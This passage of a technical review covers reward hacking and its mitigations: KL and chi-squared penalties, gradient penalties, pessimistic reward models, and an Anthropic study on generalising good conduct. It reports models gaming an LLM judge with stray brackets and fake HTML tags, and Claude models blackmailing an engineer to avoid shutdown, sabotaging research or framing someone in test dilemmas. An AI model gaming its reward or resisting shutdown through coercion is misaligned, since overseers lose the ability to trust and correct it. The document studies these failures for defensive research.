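The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. The base policy scores zero on the bound, so an agent that truly maximises the bound can't do worse than the base policy. It may do no better, however. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a better policy exists but no policy raises the bound above zero.

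A designer also has to estimate $r$ without measuring the true reward directly. Assuming the worst case, a correlation of zero, doesn't help. The proxy gain $\tilde G$ can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so with the corresponding weight no departure from the base policy would improve the objective. The guarantee also requires that the agent never does anything the base policy never does, since any such action would make $\chi^2$ infinite.

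### One rare action, different states

The KL penalties in the Diplomacy and driving studies compared only the agent's choice of action in each state with the reference policy's. Such a penalty can miss a drastic change in behaviour.

Suppose a robot works for 1,000 steps in a room with a one-way door. At each step, the base policy goes through the door with probability 1 in 100,000, so it spends about 0.5% of its time outside. A trained policy goes through with probability 1 in 100 and spends 90% of its time outside. In the room, the trained policy's actions diverge from the base policy's by 0.059 nats per step. Outside, the two policies act identically. The action divergence averages only 0.006 nats per step over the episode, but the state distributions diverge by 4.4 nats, and the $\chi^2$ divergence between them is 162.

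If the proxy gives a point for each step outside, the robot gains almost 900 points with a total action divergence of about 6 nats. Like the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the robot incurs little or no action penalty once its situation has changed. A penalty on states would continue for as long as the robot stayed outside.

A series of small changes can have the same effect. In the team's simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

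Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any correlation between 0 and 1, and for a broad family of action penalties that includes KL divergence, they construct a task in which a policy improves the penalised reward yet earns less true reward than the base policy.

### Tests in five environments

The experiments covered traffic, diabetes treatment, a pandemic, a chatbot and a simple grid world. In the diabetes task, the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost. The base policies for these two tasks and for traffic were behavioural clones of existing controllers or strategies, including some that governments had used against COVID-19.

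For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato appears watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

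| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
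| $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every task, and every penalty in the table prevented the resulting collapse. In the diabetes task, the action penalties produced no improvement over the base policy, while the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the same $\chi^2$ penalty achieved only 11%.

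These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in normal use, because the team chose the best weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. The $\chi^2$ and state-based penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights, which matters more in practice.

The chatbot has no separate results for states because the two kinds of penalty are the same in its case. A chatbot's state is the text so far, and only one sequence of words leads to each text, so any change in its actions is also a change in its states. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when a model uses tools or has long conversations with people. The chatbot's $\chi^2$ result is 0.13 better than its KL result, which is less than the variation between the KL runs. The team did not train a chatbot on the larger reward model, because enough optimisation exploited that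 model too.

### How far the resemblance to AMP goes

Like AMP, the $\chi^2$ method trains a discriminator alongside the policy. The discriminator's ideal output is $d = \ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_0)$, and the agent's reward is

$$\tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\, e^{d(s,a)}$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward. The penalty is therefore proportional to how many times more often the agent does something than the base policy does.

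The divergence behind AMP's loss differs from $\chi^2$ only in its denominator, which is $\mu_\pi + \mu_0$ instead of $\mu_0$. This caps it at 2, while $\chi^2$ has no upper limit. For the robot with the one-way door, AMP's divergence would be 1.62. If the base policy were outside only a hundredth as often, this would rise to just 1.64, while $\chi^2$ would rise from 162 to about 16,300. AMP's penalty for abandoning the demonstrated style is therefore limited, however unfamiliar the new behaviour is, while the $\chi^2$ penalty keeps growing as the behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy.

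AMP's discriminator receives only features of the body's movement, while the discriminator for the $\chi^2$ penalty receives the agent's state, including variables such as glucose levels. The theorem also requires the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Clips of a dog trotting provide no evidence about whether the robot's written reward matches what its designers want, so the bound doesn't carry over to AMP.

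The traffic results are a further reason for caution, because the version that compared states without actions barely beat the base policy and did worse than both action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues' proof covers this version only when rewards depend on the state alone. AMP doesn't receive actions either, but it does receive pairs of successive states, which reveal something about the action between them.

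### Reward overoptimisation in language models

Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of what happens when this goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

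The gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n\text{ sampling, and}\quad d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 6.25 nats and is back where it started at 25 nats. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the scores for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Larger language models gained less from the training but did not exploit the reward model more.

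In this setting, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of more preference data.

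### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

The penalty slows training and limits how far a model can improve on its starting point. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), these drawbacks led the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo to drop it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The developers of Kimi, another language model, kept it to stabilise training.

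Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show when dropping the penalty is risky. They trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A rule checked the answers in one version, and a language model judged them in another. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
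|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the rule scored answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger model's. When the judge scored them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability if trained without the penalty. Models trained without it learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer.

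Training against a rule can still cause some distortion. On a harder set of problems, a model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000.

### Penalising steep gradients

The gradient penalty in the table is Ackermann and colleagues' proposed replacement for the KL penalty. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a slightly different response would score much lower. A wrong answer that fools a judge through one odd arrangement of brackets is an example. The method therefore maximises

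$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards broad, flat maxima. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program calculates the gradient, nudges the parameters along it and calculates the gradient again.

In a separate test with learned reward models, the gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty at three model sizes. For the largest (3 billion parameters), another language model rated responses trained with the gradient penalty above reference responses 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty and 44.2% for no penalty. The same language model had supplied the training preferences, so these figures may not match what people would prefer.

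Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is limited, because a reward can be wrong over a broad, flat region, and the penalty might then steer training towards the error. Their mathematics also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete words.

A gradient penalty is meant to make the proxy more accurate where the policy ends up. It doesn't keep the model close to any reference behaviour, and it doesn't protect against behaviour that the proxy scores highly for reasons unrelated to sharp peaks.

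### Making the reward pessimistic

Another approach changes the reward model itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 responses. They then adjust the reward model to lower

$$\left(\text{average score of the picked responses} - \text{average score of reference responses}\right) + \beta \times \text{prediction error}$$

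The bracket lowers the scores of responses that the reward model may have overrated. The prediction error measures how badly the reward model predicts people's preferences, which keeps it from lowering the scores of responses that people demonstrably like.

The team used the adjusted model to train a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with human ones.

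| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to human summary | Divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward did about as well without a KL penalty as the ordinary reward did with one. Its policy was 114 nats from the reference, which shows that distance alone does not make a summary bad. But a policy that far away could be certain to do something that the reference policy had less than a 1 in $10^{49}$ chance of doing. A developer who relies on closeness to rule out unforeseen behaviour would have lost that protection, and a test of summaries can't show whether that protection was needed.

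### Penalising only doubtful images

Image generators are also prone to reward hacking. For example, a generator trained to write legible text in its pictures can produce noisy images with blurred backgrounds. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy.

The program finds these images by comparing the proxy's ranking with those of two other reward models. If the proxy ranks an image above 95% of its batch but the other two rank it above only 30% and 40%, its uncertainty score is 0.95 minus their average of 0.35, or 0.60. The method also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

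These are the results for legible text after 600 steps. An independent reward model, HPSv3, measured image quality.

| Training | Text accuracy | Image quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Selective penalty | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Selective penalty and diversity credit | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

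The full method matched the text accuracy of training without a penalty and kept the original image quality, though a good part of the recovery came from the diversity credit. On a second task, which tested whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement, quality fell from 9.70 to 9.27. A penalty on every image raised quality to 10.17, but the task score was much lower (0.81 against 0.95). The selective method therefore reduced the conflict between task score and image quality but did not remove it.

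A strong uniform KL penalty can limit how well a model learns an ability that its reference model lacks. In a further test, He et al. trained generators on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model almost never got the number right. Training with a strong KL penalty raised its accuracy to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and the selective method to 38%.

### Discriminators for language

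GAIL learns a reward by telling two sources of behaviour apart, and a similar idea applies to text. The bracketed term in Xu and colleagues' loss trains the reward model to score reference responses above those of an optimised policy. The reference responses come from a model that imitates human summaries. The prediction error in the loss adds information about preferences that GAIL doesn't use.

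In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's responses before and after preference training to find out what the training taught it. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and several from the model before training. A network learns to pick out the trained model's response by giving it the highest score. If the network is trained perfectly, its score depends on the log of how much likelier preference training made the response, so the score works as a reconstruction of the reward.

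The team then breaks the score into features and looks for those unusually active in known examples of reward hacking, such as needlessly long answers. Retraining without these features, or with a penalty on them, reduced the hacking and kept the model's abilities within 3% of their original level. The reconstructed reward correlated with the actual one at 0.89 or higher.

The discriminator in *IR³* compares text from two models, so it measures what training changed, not how far the model is from people. Replacing the trained model's responses with human ones would bring the method closer to GAIL, but the discriminator could then also pick up differences unrelated to good conduct, such as spelling mistakes. AMP's discriminator can similarly pick up sliding feet in motion clips.

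### Do examples of good conduct generalise?

Developers can also train a language model to imitate examples of how to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far this training generalises. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then used three such dilemmas to measure how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

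| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI resisting a temptation similar to those in the tests, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. To get the better examples, the team gave the model writing them extra instructions that encouraged it to discuss its values. They removed these instructions before training. The improvement held when the team made all the datasets the same size. But the instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating reasons.

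The best evidence of generalisation comes from the advice examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests, in which the model itself has to act. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why).

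A model with a low score on the dilemmas could still misbehave elsewhere. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits, where training on the advice examples produced the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

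Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about rogue AIs. Two results support this explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety exercises reduced misbehaviour, even though the exercises didn't need the tools. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the test dilemmas.
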